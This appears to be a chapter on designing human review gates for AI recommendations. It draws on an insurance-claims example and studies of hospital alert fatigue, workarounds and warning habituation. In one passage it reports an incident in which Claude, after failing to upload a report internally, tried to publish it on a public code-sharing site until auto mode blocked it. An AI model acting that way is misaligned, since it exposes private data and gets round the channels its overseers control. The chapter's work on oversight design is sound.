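Answering first suits the insurer because its reviewer can decide a claim in five minutes without the AI. She would do so only for the 20 claims a day that the filter picks out. The gate could work like this:

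1. The screen shows the plumber's report beside the policy's exclusions, without the AI's recommendation.
2. The reviewer marks the sentence in the report that gives the cause of the damage. She then picks the exclusion that comes closest to applying and says whether it applies.
3. She chooses to pay, refuse or refer the claim.
4. The screen shows the AI's recommendation, with the sentence and the exclusion it relied on.
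5. If the two agree on all three, the decision takes effect. If they differ on anything, she sees the two answers side by side, chooses a final verdict and marks the evidence that settles it, whichever side she takes.

In the slow leak example, the AI recommends payment because the customer's claim form mentions a burst pipe. Before she sees that recommendation, the reviewer finds the plumber's remark that a joint had been leaking for months, picks the exclusion for gradual damage and chooses to refuse. She would then have to abandon both her own answer and the sentence that supports it to approve the claim by mistake.

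The second step asks for the closest exclusion because "no exclusion applies" would be the right answer for most sound claims, and she could learn to give it without reading. The closest exclusion varies from claim to claim. Naming it also makes her consider the most likely reason the recommendation could be wrong, which retyping "slow leak" would not do.

She could still cheat by marking any sentence, picking any exclusion and choosing to pay. If the policy has twelve exclusions, a random pick will match the AI's about one time in twelve, so she would have to go through the fifth step on nearly every claim. That makes guessing slower, but it would probably still take less than five minutes, so the gate doesn't fully meet condition (b). The insurer could partly fix this by sending some mismatches to a colleague, who would notice if the marked sentence had nothing to do with the damage.

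The gate also can't catch an error that the reviewer and the AI both make. If the plumber's report is wrong, they will probably agree on the wrong answer.

Suppose the extra marking and picking takes 30 seconds a claim. That adds ten minutes a day to the 100 she already spends on these claims, which costs $20. Suppose also that thinking for herself leads her to reject another 5% of the correct recommendations, which costs $140 a day. Each percentage point added to her catch rate is worth $60 a day, so the new gate would pay for itself if it raised that rate from 60% to 63%.

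## Close the ways round the gate and keep one for emergencies

The answer-first gate protects only the claims that go through it. If a team leader can also release payments from a spreadsheet, or the AI system can still pay small claims through an older program, some wrong recommendations will take effect no matter how good the gate's questions are. Condition (a) of the two-part test, that no route leads around the gate, therefore needs separate work.

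### Start from the effect and work backwards

A diagram of the intended process rarely reveals a bypass, because it shows the route the designer had in mind. It is safer to start from the effect, such as money leaving the insurer's account, and look for everything that could cause it:

1. Write down the effect in plain words.
2. List every program, account and person able to cause it, including the AI system's own accounts and anyone who can instruct the bank by phone.
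3. For each one, find the point at which software would refuse if nobody had completed the gate. If there is no such point, the route is a bypass.
4. Try each route from an ordinary account, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises for coding agents.
5. Once the gate is running, compare the effects with the gate's records.

The last step can uncover routes that nobody thought of. Suppose the filter picked out 100 claims in a week, the bank paid 70 of them, and the gate recorded 64 approvals. Six payments bypassed the gate, and the insurer can ask the people involved how that happened.

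The list should also cover ways to keep a case from reaching the gate. For example, someone at the insurer could leave out the detail that makes the filter pick a claim. *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, a TechTarget article on the review of hard stops by Powers and colleagues, mentions a study in which the researchers suspected users of entering false data to stay below the threshold for a block. In another study, a hospital put a hard stop in its template for chemotherapy notes. Clinicians said they avoided the template because of it, and they documented no more than before.

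The people who do the work usually know these routes better than the designer does. In many hospitals, a nurse giving a drug has to scan one barcode on the package and another on the patient's wristband. In *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (2018), van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues found workarounds in 66% of administrations, and more errors where nurses used them. The workarounds may not have caused all those errors, since a rushed nurse is prone to both. The study's protocol, published under the same title, cites Koppel and colleagues, who catalogued 15 types of workaround, such as sticking patients' barcodes to a computer cart, and 31 causes. A designer therefore has to ask people why they go round the gate as well as how.

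Nurses can also scan a copy of the wristband away from the bedside, as Weatherford and colleagues point out. The scan then confirms that the barcode is right, but not that the patient is there. The US guide they helped to update now recommends biometric checks before some kinds of care. A palm scan, for example, works only if the patient is present. These checks have problems too, including privacy laws and facial recognition that may be less accurate for Black patients. Even so, other gates should also check the thing that matters rather than a token that people can separate from it.

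### Common bypasses and their repairs

Software can close some bypasses. Others need a better-placed gate, because people would find a way round a new block.

| Bypass | Repair | Kind of repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't ask again" | Limit the permission to the exact action and let it expire | Technical |
| A broad standing permission | Have software ignore rules that allow almost anything | Technical |
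| Bulk approval | Tie each approval to one case or, if the cases really are alike, ask once about the rule that covers them | Technical, or a better-placed gate |
| A second channel, such as a phone call to the bank | Put the gate where all the channels meet | Better-placed gate |
| A colleague's login | Give everyone an account that lets them do their job, then require a personal sign-in | Technical |
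| Filler text in a reason field | Ask for the deciding evidence before the verdict | Better-placed gate |
| A reason written by another AI | Do the same, and have a colleague ask about a few cases in person | Better-placed gate |

A gate in the claims screen doesn't control the insurer's other channels. Every channel leads to the payment system, so software there should block payment of any filtered claim without an approval on record. The approval should name the claim, the payee and the amount, so that nobody can reuse it after changing the amount.

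An AI agent can also switch to a channel that the gate doesn't cover. Anthropic describes an incident at the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A gate on the internal drive alone would have missed this attempt, but auto mode blocked it and asked the user what to do next.

People often share logins because they haven't been given their own. In a survey of 299 medical staff described in Relias Media's *Most Clinicians Admit to Sharing EMR Passwords*, 73% said they had used a colleague's password to open patient records. Among students, 77% said they had done so because nobody had given them an account, as did 83% of interns. A stricter sign-in would have locked them out of records they needed for their work, so staff need their own accounts before sign-in is tightened.

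Software can't reliably tell whether a reviewer wrote a reason or pasted one from a chatbot, and the chatbot's version may well be better written, so a ban on pasting would be hard to enforce. The insurer's gate avoids most of the problem because the reviewer has to mark a sentence in the plumber's report. She could have an AI find the sentence too, but a colleague who asks her why that sentence settles the claim will soon learn whether she read it.

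### Standing permissions in Claude Code

A standing permission lets an action through without a prompt whenever it recurs. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Five per cent had allowed every shell command. Another 43% had allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same, since a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can.

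If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written one that lets almost anything through. Many of them probably just wanted to stop approving the same test run. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. These figures may have changed since auto mode became the default in August 2026.

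Anthropic's auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, so the classifier checks the commands that rule would have allowed. It doesn't change the user's settings file, and the rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic has also designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets elsewhere. A user can still bypass the classifier by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand, but must then decide about that one action instead of relying on a rule written months ago.

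### A limit that people worked around

US safety guidance used to advise hospitals to let clinicians open only one patient record at a time, to prevent orders for the wrong patient. Adelman and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 3,356 clinicians in a large New York health system to a limit of one record or four. They counted an order as a wrong-patient error if the clinician retracted it and soon placed it for another patient. Across 4.49 million order sessions between October 2015 and April 2017, these errors occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 sessions with the one-record limit and 88.0 with the four-record limit. The odds ratio was 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.20), so the stricter limit is unlikely to have reduced the odds of an error by more than about 10%.

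The limit may have changed clinicians' behaviour too little to matter, since those who could open four records had only one open in 66% of their sessions. Workarounds may also have weakened it. In *Clinician Experience of Electronic Health Record Configurations Displaying 1 vs 4 Records* (2019), a survey of the trial's participants, clinicians limited to one record reported using colleagues' logins, opening records on several computers, copying information between charts and giving orders verbally. Using a colleague's login can also hide an error from the researchers, because the trial's error measure, retract-and-reorder, counts only orders that the same clinician cancels and places again.

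Clinicians also reported forgotten tasks, abandoned orders and incorrect notes in the survey. The survey doesn't show how common any of this was, and only 43% of those eligible replied. Satisfaction was 42.7% with the one-record limit and 96.2% without it. Yet according to EHRIntelligence's *Restricted EHR Configuration Does Not Improve Clinician Efficiency, Study Finds*, an analysis of 2,556 of the trial's clinicians found no difference in efficiency. Clinicians may have gone round the limit because it felt slow, or going round it may have helped them keep up with colleagues who didn't have it.

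Weatherford and colleagues say the updated guide dropped the limit because of the borrowed logins and verbal orders as well as the lack of benefit. A designer should find out what people use a route for before closing it. If they need it to do their jobs, they may find a worse one.

### A block that worked and still had to stop

A block can do harm even when people obey it. Strom and colleagues, whose pop-up about painkillers did no better than a passive warning, also tested an alert that blocked clinicians from ordering warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding from warfarin much more likely. Pharmacists at the two Philadelphia hospitals already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the alert or the existing phone calls.

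Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, calls the alert a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it only by a deliberately inconvenient method. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) write that clinicians could either phone the pharmacist or enter one particular reason, the prevention of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. Clinicians entered that reason only seven times.

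The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 cases (13.5%) in the control group. The comparison may overstate the alert's effect, because a pharmacist who phoned after 15 minutes was too late to change the count. The effect weakened after the first three months, although the groups still differed at the end.

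The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial early because four patients in the alert group had not received a drug when they needed it. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, none was harmed. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the control group.

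At the control group's rate, the 194 alerts would have produced about 26 desirable responses, so the alert added about 85, or 21 for each delay. Whether that benefit justified the delays depends on how many of those 85 orders would have led to bleeding, which Strom and Schinnar say is unclear from the trial.

The alert's wording may have caused some of the delays. It included an instruction to contact the pharmacy if a patient urgently needed the antibiotic, but a clinician ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic saw only an instruction to stop the antibiotic. It didn't cover patients who needed both drugs. After the trial, when the hospitals relied on the pharmacist's phone call again, about 300 patients a year still received both, and Strom told Penn Medicine that this was sometimes warranted. HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* reports that clinicians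 in the alert group reordered the blocked drug 83 times, and 78 of those orders were for warfarin.

### What a safe exception needs

The Philadelphia alert had two exceptions, but patients still went without their drugs, so an exception has to work for someone in a hurry. Suppose a burst pipe makes a family's home unusable on a Friday evening, and the insurer's filter holds their claim because a document is missing. The gate shouldn't make them wait until Monday for a hotel.

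The reviewer needs a named person to call, and a deputy in case that person is busy. "Ask a manager" is too vague, because each manager can assume that another will answer. The insurer should base the deadline for a reply on how much harm waiting would do, which here might mean 30 minutes. It also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody replies. The reviewer could go ahead with a small payment alone while the software notifies both contacts, but she should wait for a reply before deleting a live database.

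She should also record a reason, mainly so that someone can check it later. It should include details a colleague can verify, such as "The family has nowhere to sleep tonight, and the plumber confirmed the burst pipe by phone at 18:10", rather than just "Urgent".

Someone who neither requested nor approved the exception should review it within a day or two, while mistakes can still be corrected. The reviewer should also look at exceptions together. If thirty of them involve the same missing document, the filter is probably holding claims it should let through, and gating fewer claims would help more than making exceptions stricter.

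Finally, each exception should release as little as possible. The insurer could allow one payment of up to $2,000 for accommodation and keep the rest of the claim behind the gate. A monthly quota on exceptions is riskier, because it could block a payment in a real emergency. After ten exceptions in a month, each further use can alert a manager without blocking the payment.

Using the exception should take more effort than completing the gate, or tired reviewers will treat it as a shortcut. A phone call works well because it can take only minutes, but few people would want to make 20 a day. An AI agent should not be able to invoke the exception for itself.

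### When a second approver adds scrutiny

Many organisations require a second approver for ordinary high-stakes decisions too. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the arithmetic behind this. If one person finds 70% of faults, a second person with the same skill, working completely independently, raises the pair's total to 91% (1 − 0.3²).

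By the same calculation, a second reviewer at the insurer would raise the catch rate on the 20 filtered claims from 60% to 84%, saving another $1,440 a day. Her time would cost $200 and her extra false rejections about $133, so she would be worth the cost if she caught at least 14% of the errors the first reviewer missed.

Two people are seldom completely independent, though. Each may make less effort because the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek looked for it in two experiments with simulated mammograms. In each, about 20 people searched the images alone and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. When the second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks, they showed no sign of loafing. The pairs found more targets than people working alone, but also raised more false alarms. When the second inspectors could see the marks, they spent significantly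 less time searching than the first inspectors, found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone. The groups were small, so the experiments could have missed moderate loafing.

Earlier studies that Cymek reviews had worse results. People who monitored a simulated chemical plant in pairs each checked fewer of its automated decisions than people who monitored it alone. In one of these studies, the pair together did not check a significantly larger share than one person did. In another experiment, people who proofread a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors. This did not happen when the colleague was less reliable. An accurate AI system and a careful first reviewer could therefore make the second approver less careful.

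Effort alone doesn't make reviewers independent either. If the file contains evidence of only 60% of the errors, two diligent reviewers will find the same 60%.

Hospitals have long used second approvers, and many require two nurses to check certain drugs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, report that nurses did the required check for between about half and nearly all doses. They often skipped it because no second nurse was available or they thought the risk was low. Some second checks only confirmed what the first nurse had said, and junior nurses could be reluctant to question a senior colleague, problems that signatures from both nurses don't reveal.

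There is little good evidence that double-checking drugs reduces errors. An earlier review that Zhao and colleagues cite found three good studies. One found fewer errors, one found no difference, and one measured only whether nurses did the check. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications after a single check and 2.12 after a double check. That is about one fewer error per 1,160 double checks, and the researchers who ran the comparison doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

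A colleague's opinion can also make a reviewer more sceptical without helping her tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who saw second opinions from their peers accepted fewer of an AI model's wrong recommendations but also rejected more of its correct ones. The insurer might accept that exchange, since a missed error costs it five times as much as a false rejection, but an organisation with the opposite costs should not.

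If the second approver is another AI, its agreement may make the human reviewer less careful. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people relied more on AI advice when all three AIs on a panel agreed. Disagreement in panels of five made people less willing to follow the majority, but did not necessarily make their decisions more accurate. Two similar models may well give the same wrong answer. The insurer could run the second AI before the reviewer sees the claim, send the claim to the gate if the two AIs disagree, and not tell her if they agree.

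For its most expensive claims, the insurer could have two people answer without seeing each other's verdict, and let the software compare them. That won't work for the family with the burst pipe, because the colleague on call hears about the claim from the reviewer who wants to pay it. He can still check one fact himself, for instance by phoning the plumber.

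## Keep people from learning to ignore the gate

On most days, the insurer's reviewer faces the same screen 20 times. Suppose she catches 63% of the errors in the gate's first month and 30% a year later. At least three different processes could have caused this decline, which many people would call "alert fatigue", and a fix for one may not help with the others.

Habituation means she notices the screen less because she has seen it so often. Learned irrelevance means she notices it as well as ever but expects a false alarm, because most of the past claims it stopped were fine. That expectation can be reasonable, since 14 of the 20 claims the filter picks each day have correct recommendations. Fatigue comes from too much work. She may believe a claim needs thought but have no time or energy left to think.

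| | Habituation | Learned irrelevance | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| It grows with | The number of times she has seen the prompt | The share of past prompts that were false alarms | The work she has already done that day |
| After a few days away, she | Partly recovers | Hardly recovers | Recovers |
| If the prompt looks different, she | Does better | Does better briefly, if at all | Does no better |
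| If more of the alarms are true, she | Does little better | Does better once she has learned it | Does little better |

The three are hard to separate because a long session adds to all of them. Anthropic's testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts. The later group had seen more prompts, found more of them harmless and done more work.

The insurer could change one thing at a time. If the reviewer does other demanding work all morning and starts on the gated claims after lunch, fatigue would make her miss errors from the first claim, while habituation would make her miss more as she reviewed more claims. To look for learned irrelevance, the insurer could compare two kinds of claim that she sees equally often and at the same time of day. If the filter is usually right about missing documents and usually wrong about gradual damage, she will probably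 miss a larger share of the errors in the gradual-damage claims, provided the errors in both kinds are equally hard to spot.

### How fast people stop looking

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured habituation by scanning 15 people's brains and tracking their eye movements at the same time each day for a five-day working week. Each day, participants saw 40 security warnings four times each. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed each time, with an added symbol, a red background, or an animation that made the warning jiggle or grow. Participants also saw ordinary software screens, including 20 new ones every day. The new screens helped the researchers distinguish habituation from tiredness, because a tired person would respond less to them too.

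Activity in the brain's visual areas fell with each repetition. The average number of points where participants' eyes stopped on each image fell 19%, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Some of the loss recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the week's decline, and the scans showed no significant recovery on the last day. Participants habituated more slowly to the changing warnings, but their response to these recovered no more overnight than their response to the unchanging ones.

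Participants only rated how severe each warning was, so the scans can't show whether they would have obeyed it. Vance and colleagues tested that outside the laboratory, with 102 students who installed and ranked three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be able to do. The students had been told to refuse any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and they had passed a quiz on these rules. They saw about five warnings a day, 37% of which listed one of the forbidden permissions.

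At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, that rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Changing the appearance therefore prevented about two-thirds of the decline.

The students may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, which would be learned irrelevance. But both groups could learn that equally well, so the gap between them is better evidence of habituation. Some of the changing warnings were animated, which may have slowed people down as well as drawn their attention. Students were also more likely to refuse a risky app after a day or more without warnings, but that result is fragile because it was significant only in a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect in only one direction.

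An earlier study by the same group, *From Warning to Wallpaper*, also found signs that people habituate less to warnings that change, both in brain scans of 25 people and in mouse movements recorded on the computers of 80 others.

### Reflexes from other dialogs

People can already be habituated to a new gate on its first day. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study in which people who had habituated to ordinary notifications also responded less to security warnings. This can happen even when people know the difference between the two. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different from the notifications or required a different kind of response. An insurer that builds its gate from the same pop-up that announces software updates would lose this benefit.

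People can carry over a habitual response from one dialog to another, as well as a habit of not paying attention. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. The more the dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more readily people accepted. Böhme and Köpsell presume that years of compulsory licence agreements had taught people to accept anything that looked like one. This interpretation is plausible, but they didn't measure what each user had clicked on before. People also consented less often when the request was polite or the button's wording made clear that they had a choice. People may therefore click a gate's button by reflex if it says "I accept" but not if it says "Pay this claim".

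### Click-through varies between warnings

People ignore some warnings more often than others, so years of pop-ups haven't made click-through inevitable. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt observed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Firefox users continued past 10% of malware and phishing warnings, while Chrome users continued past 25%. The gap was wider for SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't verify a site's encrypted connection. Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings* gives those rates as 33% for Firefox and 70% for Chrome.

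People weren't randomly assigned to browsers, so some of the difference may come from who uses each browser and which sites they visit. But Firefox users also ignored SSL warnings more than three times as often as malware warnings. That could be because people have learned to ignore SSL warnings, which a site owner's harmless mistake can set off. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that people's browsing history affected how they responded to Chrome's malware warnings. Someone who has used a site safely for years has some reason to think the warning is wrong.

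*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) reports that better designs had raised the share of people who heeded browser warnings, although many still didn't understand them.

### When ignoring the alarm is reasonable

Medicine has the most evidence on how people learn to ignore alerts, because hospital software produces many false alarms. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. Experts judged 29.4% to 100% of those overrides appropriate. The appropriate share was at least 63% for allergy alerts but ranged from 0 to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

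In an extreme case, clinicians at a hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug-allergy alerts they received in 2023 (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*). Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the drug before, usually after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that software could safely drop 52% to 70% of the alerts, although a patient who has received a drug hasn't necessarily tolerated it.

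Clinicians at this hospital overrode 98.5% of alerts even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. They seem to have responded to the type of alert, with little regard for its content. False alarms therefore take time and can also lead people to stop looking for the true ones.

Alerts can still improve decisions even when people override most of them. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing with alerts. The proportion was lower among randomised trials (8 of 13), and most of the studies failed to meet the reviewers' quality criteria.

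### Repeats, volume and workload

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the explanations using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept reminders for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference.

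If each added reminder causes the 30% drop in acceptance, adding one can reduce the total number that clinicians act on. A clinician who receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on an average of 0.6. A fourth reminder would cut the acceptance rate to 14%, and the clinician would then act on an average of 0.56. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit.

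But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians without changing how many reminders anyone received, so some other difference between the clinicians could explain the pattern. Clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats if they had overridden it the first time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. These figures are also hard to interpret, because some clinicians were presumably standing by a sound decision, for instance because the patient didn't want the vaccine.

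The researchers also followed six new reminders and found no general decline in acceptance in the months after they were introduced. This seems to contradict the security studies, but the clinicians were already receiving a median of more than 4,000 reminders a year and may have habituated to the format by then. Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

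A yearly count of visits is a crude measure of fatigue because it doesn't show how rushed a clinician was when a reminder appeared. Bell, Garfield and colleagues directly observed prescribers on three cardiac wards in London for *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018). Prescribers overrode 80% of alerts during ward rounds and 51% at other times. They overrode an alert to assess the patient's risk of blood clots 14 times out of 15 on ward rounds and 6 times out of 19 otherwise. The alert was the same in both settings, so habituation and learned irrelevance can't easily explain the gap.

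Doctors told Bell and colleagues that the ward round moved on to the next patient before they could finish the assessment, so they did it in the afternoon. Doctors who overrode the alert during rounds may often have been postponing the assessment. Moving the alert to the afternoon would probably help more than redesigning it.

People can also ignore alerts without feeling tired of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician said of a system's poor alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A staff survey about fatigue would miss people who have learned to ignore alerts in this way.

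### Compare the remedies

| Remedy | What it mainly repairs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A higher share of true alarms | Learned irrelevance | Fairly strong: controlled experiments on rare targets, supported by hospital records |
| Changed appearance | Habituation | Fairly strong over a few weeks: laboratory studies and a randomised field experiment |
| Fewer gates | All three | Moderate: a large comparison of clinicians, without randomisation |
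| Severity tiers | Learned irrelevance and fatigue | Weak: single-site studies of feasibility |
| Changed questions | Habituation and stock answers | Indirect: an inference from the studies of changed appearance |

The designer should usually start by removing gates, although two other remedies have better evidence. Removing a gate that costs more than it saves is worthwhile even if nobody becomes more attentive. With the insurer's figures and a catch rate of 60%, a gate pays for itself only if more than about 3% of the recommendations it covers are wrong. The insurer should remove the gate for any type of claim with an error rate below that. This also raises the share of wrong recommendations among those still gated.

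Ancker and colleagues cite a project in which a hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts, and pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The rate could have fallen this much without pharmacists paying any more attention. Suppose the software shows 100 alerts and pharmacists accept seven. If the hospital removes 50 alerts that they always override, they will still accept seven of the remaining 50, and the override rate will be 86%. To find out whether people have become more attentive, a designer has to check whether they accept more of the alerts that remained.

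A pilot trial at the University of Michigan tested alerts that were selective from the start (Smith, Lanham and colleagues, 2024, *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*). The alerts appeared when a doctor's order for one of two anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, didn't follow the drug's official instructions. The designers tested several versions with clinicians and left out alerts about liver function because experts don't agree on clear dosing rules for it. Prescribers changed the order in 83 of 243 encounters (34%). False alarms made up 6.6%, and the average prescriber had fewer than two of these encounters in nine months.

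By comparison, clinicians in Ancker's study accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. But the Michigan result doesn't show that selectivity made the difference, because everyone in the pilot saw an alert and the two groups differed only in whether it offered a referral to a pharmacist. Nobody knows how many of the 83 orders the prescribers or a pharmacist would have corrected anyway. The 34% is also not far above the 25% and 28% in Strom and colleagues' trial of warfarin alerts, though that trial counted responses differently.

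With severity tiers, a gate interrupts people only for the most dangerous cases and shows other warnings without interrupting. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that such tiers have proved feasible at individual sites. They may still not catch more errors, and they can fail if the top tier looks like the others. Citigroup's software divided its warnings into hard and soft but listed all 711 in one box. In Alabama, every allergy alert halted the order in the same way, whatever the recorded reaction, and clinicians overrode nearly all the alerts.

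Changing a gate's appearance is easy, but it doesn't make the warnings more accurate. If the reviewer ignores the gate because it is usually wrong, a red border will at best get her to look again and find another sound claim. Vance and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people ignored risky warnings less often when the option buttons changed position, but someone who decides 20 claims a day might then press the wrong button. The insurer could vary the colour or add a symbol and leave the evidence and the buttons where they are.

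### Reasoning can become routine too

A gate that requires reviewers to explain their reasoning should resist habituation better than a warning, because they can't finish without giving an answer. In the dialog experiments in *Harder to Ignore*, designs that made people interact with the text stayed effective after people had seen them repeatedly. But reviewers can still learn a stock answer and repeat it without thinking.

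In Alabama, clinicians had to choose a reason for each override. Masud and colleagues heard in informal conversations that clinicians often expect the alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. The blood-clot alert in London also required a reason, and one prescriber there admitted sometimes clicking without looking.

A reviewer could learn to pass the insurer's answer-first gate without judging the claim. Its questions may have predictable answers. If the closest exclusion for most water-damage claims is gradual damage, she can pick it without opening the report. She also has less work when her answers match the AI's, so after a few hundred claims she may become good at predicting what it will say. Predicting is quicker than judging the claim, but it is useless when the AI is wrong. Sending only mismatches to a colleague would never reveal this habit, so the insurer should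 send some matching answers too.

Changing the questions might help, as long as each version still requires the comparison that matters. The gate could switch between two questions whose answers depend on the claim: which exclusion comes closest to applying, and which fact in the plumber's report would reverse the verdict if it were false.

There is little evidence on how long reasoning gates keep working. The experiments with meals, essays and AI-written plans each gave people a small set of tasks, so they can't show what happens after months of daily use. The longer studies tested simpler steps, with mixed results. Green's identity dialog kept most of its effect for two years, but the near-hard stop on warfarin began to weaken after three months. An insurer that installs a reasoning gate should therefore expect its effect to change, and should keep measuring the catch rate long after the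 first month, for example by planting errors.

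## Build a gate into a conversation with an AI assistant

The questions on a form stay the same, so the insurer's reviewer may learn stock answers. An AI assistant can write a new question for each case, read the reply, and ask again if the reply doesn't answer it. It can ask for the user's view before giving its own, hold back part of the answer, or question one of the user's assumptions. Before doing something irreversible, it can ask for a specific confirmation.

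But a question in a chat doesn't block anything by itself. Software behind a button waits until someone presses it, whereas a user can answer the assistant's question with "just do it", and the assistant may then go ahead. The assistant may also fail to ask a needed question because of its own mistake. If it wrongly treats a folder as backed up, it won't ask about the backup. Poonsiriwong and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping their warning program separate from the chatbot it monitored.

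Tone may matter too. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people answered questions with the help of either a warm or a neutral chatbot, and could also search the web. The warm style made them more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. The experiment didn't test gates, but users may well give a quick "yes" to a gate question that comes with praise for their plan.

### Ask something that "yes" doesn't answer

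Suppose a woman asks an assistant to delete a folder of family photos from her online storage because she believes she has copied them to a drive at home. The assistant asks, "Are you sure?" She types "yes", and the assistant deletes the folder. She would have given the same answer whether the drive held all of the photos or none.

Now suppose the assistant first compares the folder with the drive. It tells her that her backup on the drive is missing 172 of the 1,312 photos, and asks whether to copy those first, keep them online or delete them too. She can't answer that with "yes", so she has to choose. If nothing is missing, the assistant can skip the question, so she faces fewer gates.

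This works only for problems the assistant can detect. If it can't read the drive, it could ask her how many photos are on it. She would have to look, find 1,140, and type that number, and software could compare it with the number in the folder. A made-up answer would almost never match, as long as the folder's total isn't on her screen. "Have you checked your backup?" covers the same risk, but she can answer it without looking at the drive.

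The assistant also has to choose when to ask. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people ignored warnings much less often when the warnings came at a quiet moment instead of interrupting a task. The assistant could wait until the woman has finished giving instructions and ask just before it deletes anything.

### Six chatbots that slow people down

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested obstacles that apply to every exchange with a chatbot. Their 24 participants each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. They wrote one with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI, and one with each of six altered chatbots. After each paragraph, they rated the workload and how much the writing felt like their own.

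| Design | What it does | Rise in sense of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | Replies only with questions that challenge the user's premises | 2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Requires a prompt of at least 20 words and replies with about half as many words as the user wrote | 1.92 |
| Less is More | Replies with one sentence at a time | 1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | Hides the reply again after 15 seconds | 1.21 |
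| User Echo | Makes the user write a tentative answer before it replies | 1.04 |
| Hold Reveal | Shows the reply only while the user holds down four keys | 1.00 |

The last column compares each design with the ordinary chatbot, which averaged 2.00 on a five-point scale. All six designs also increased workload and writing time. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with Think Multiplier.

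Later in the session, participants tried to recall what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.38 for paragraphs written with the ordinary chatbot and about 0.78 for those written with Elenchus. Every design significantly improved recall except User Echo, which asks for the user's view first. This weakens the case for having an assistant do that. Chen and Gero suggest that once people had given their view, the chatbot could still supply finished text for them to adopt. The insurer's answer-first gate reduces this risk by making the reviewer settle any mismatch with evidence.

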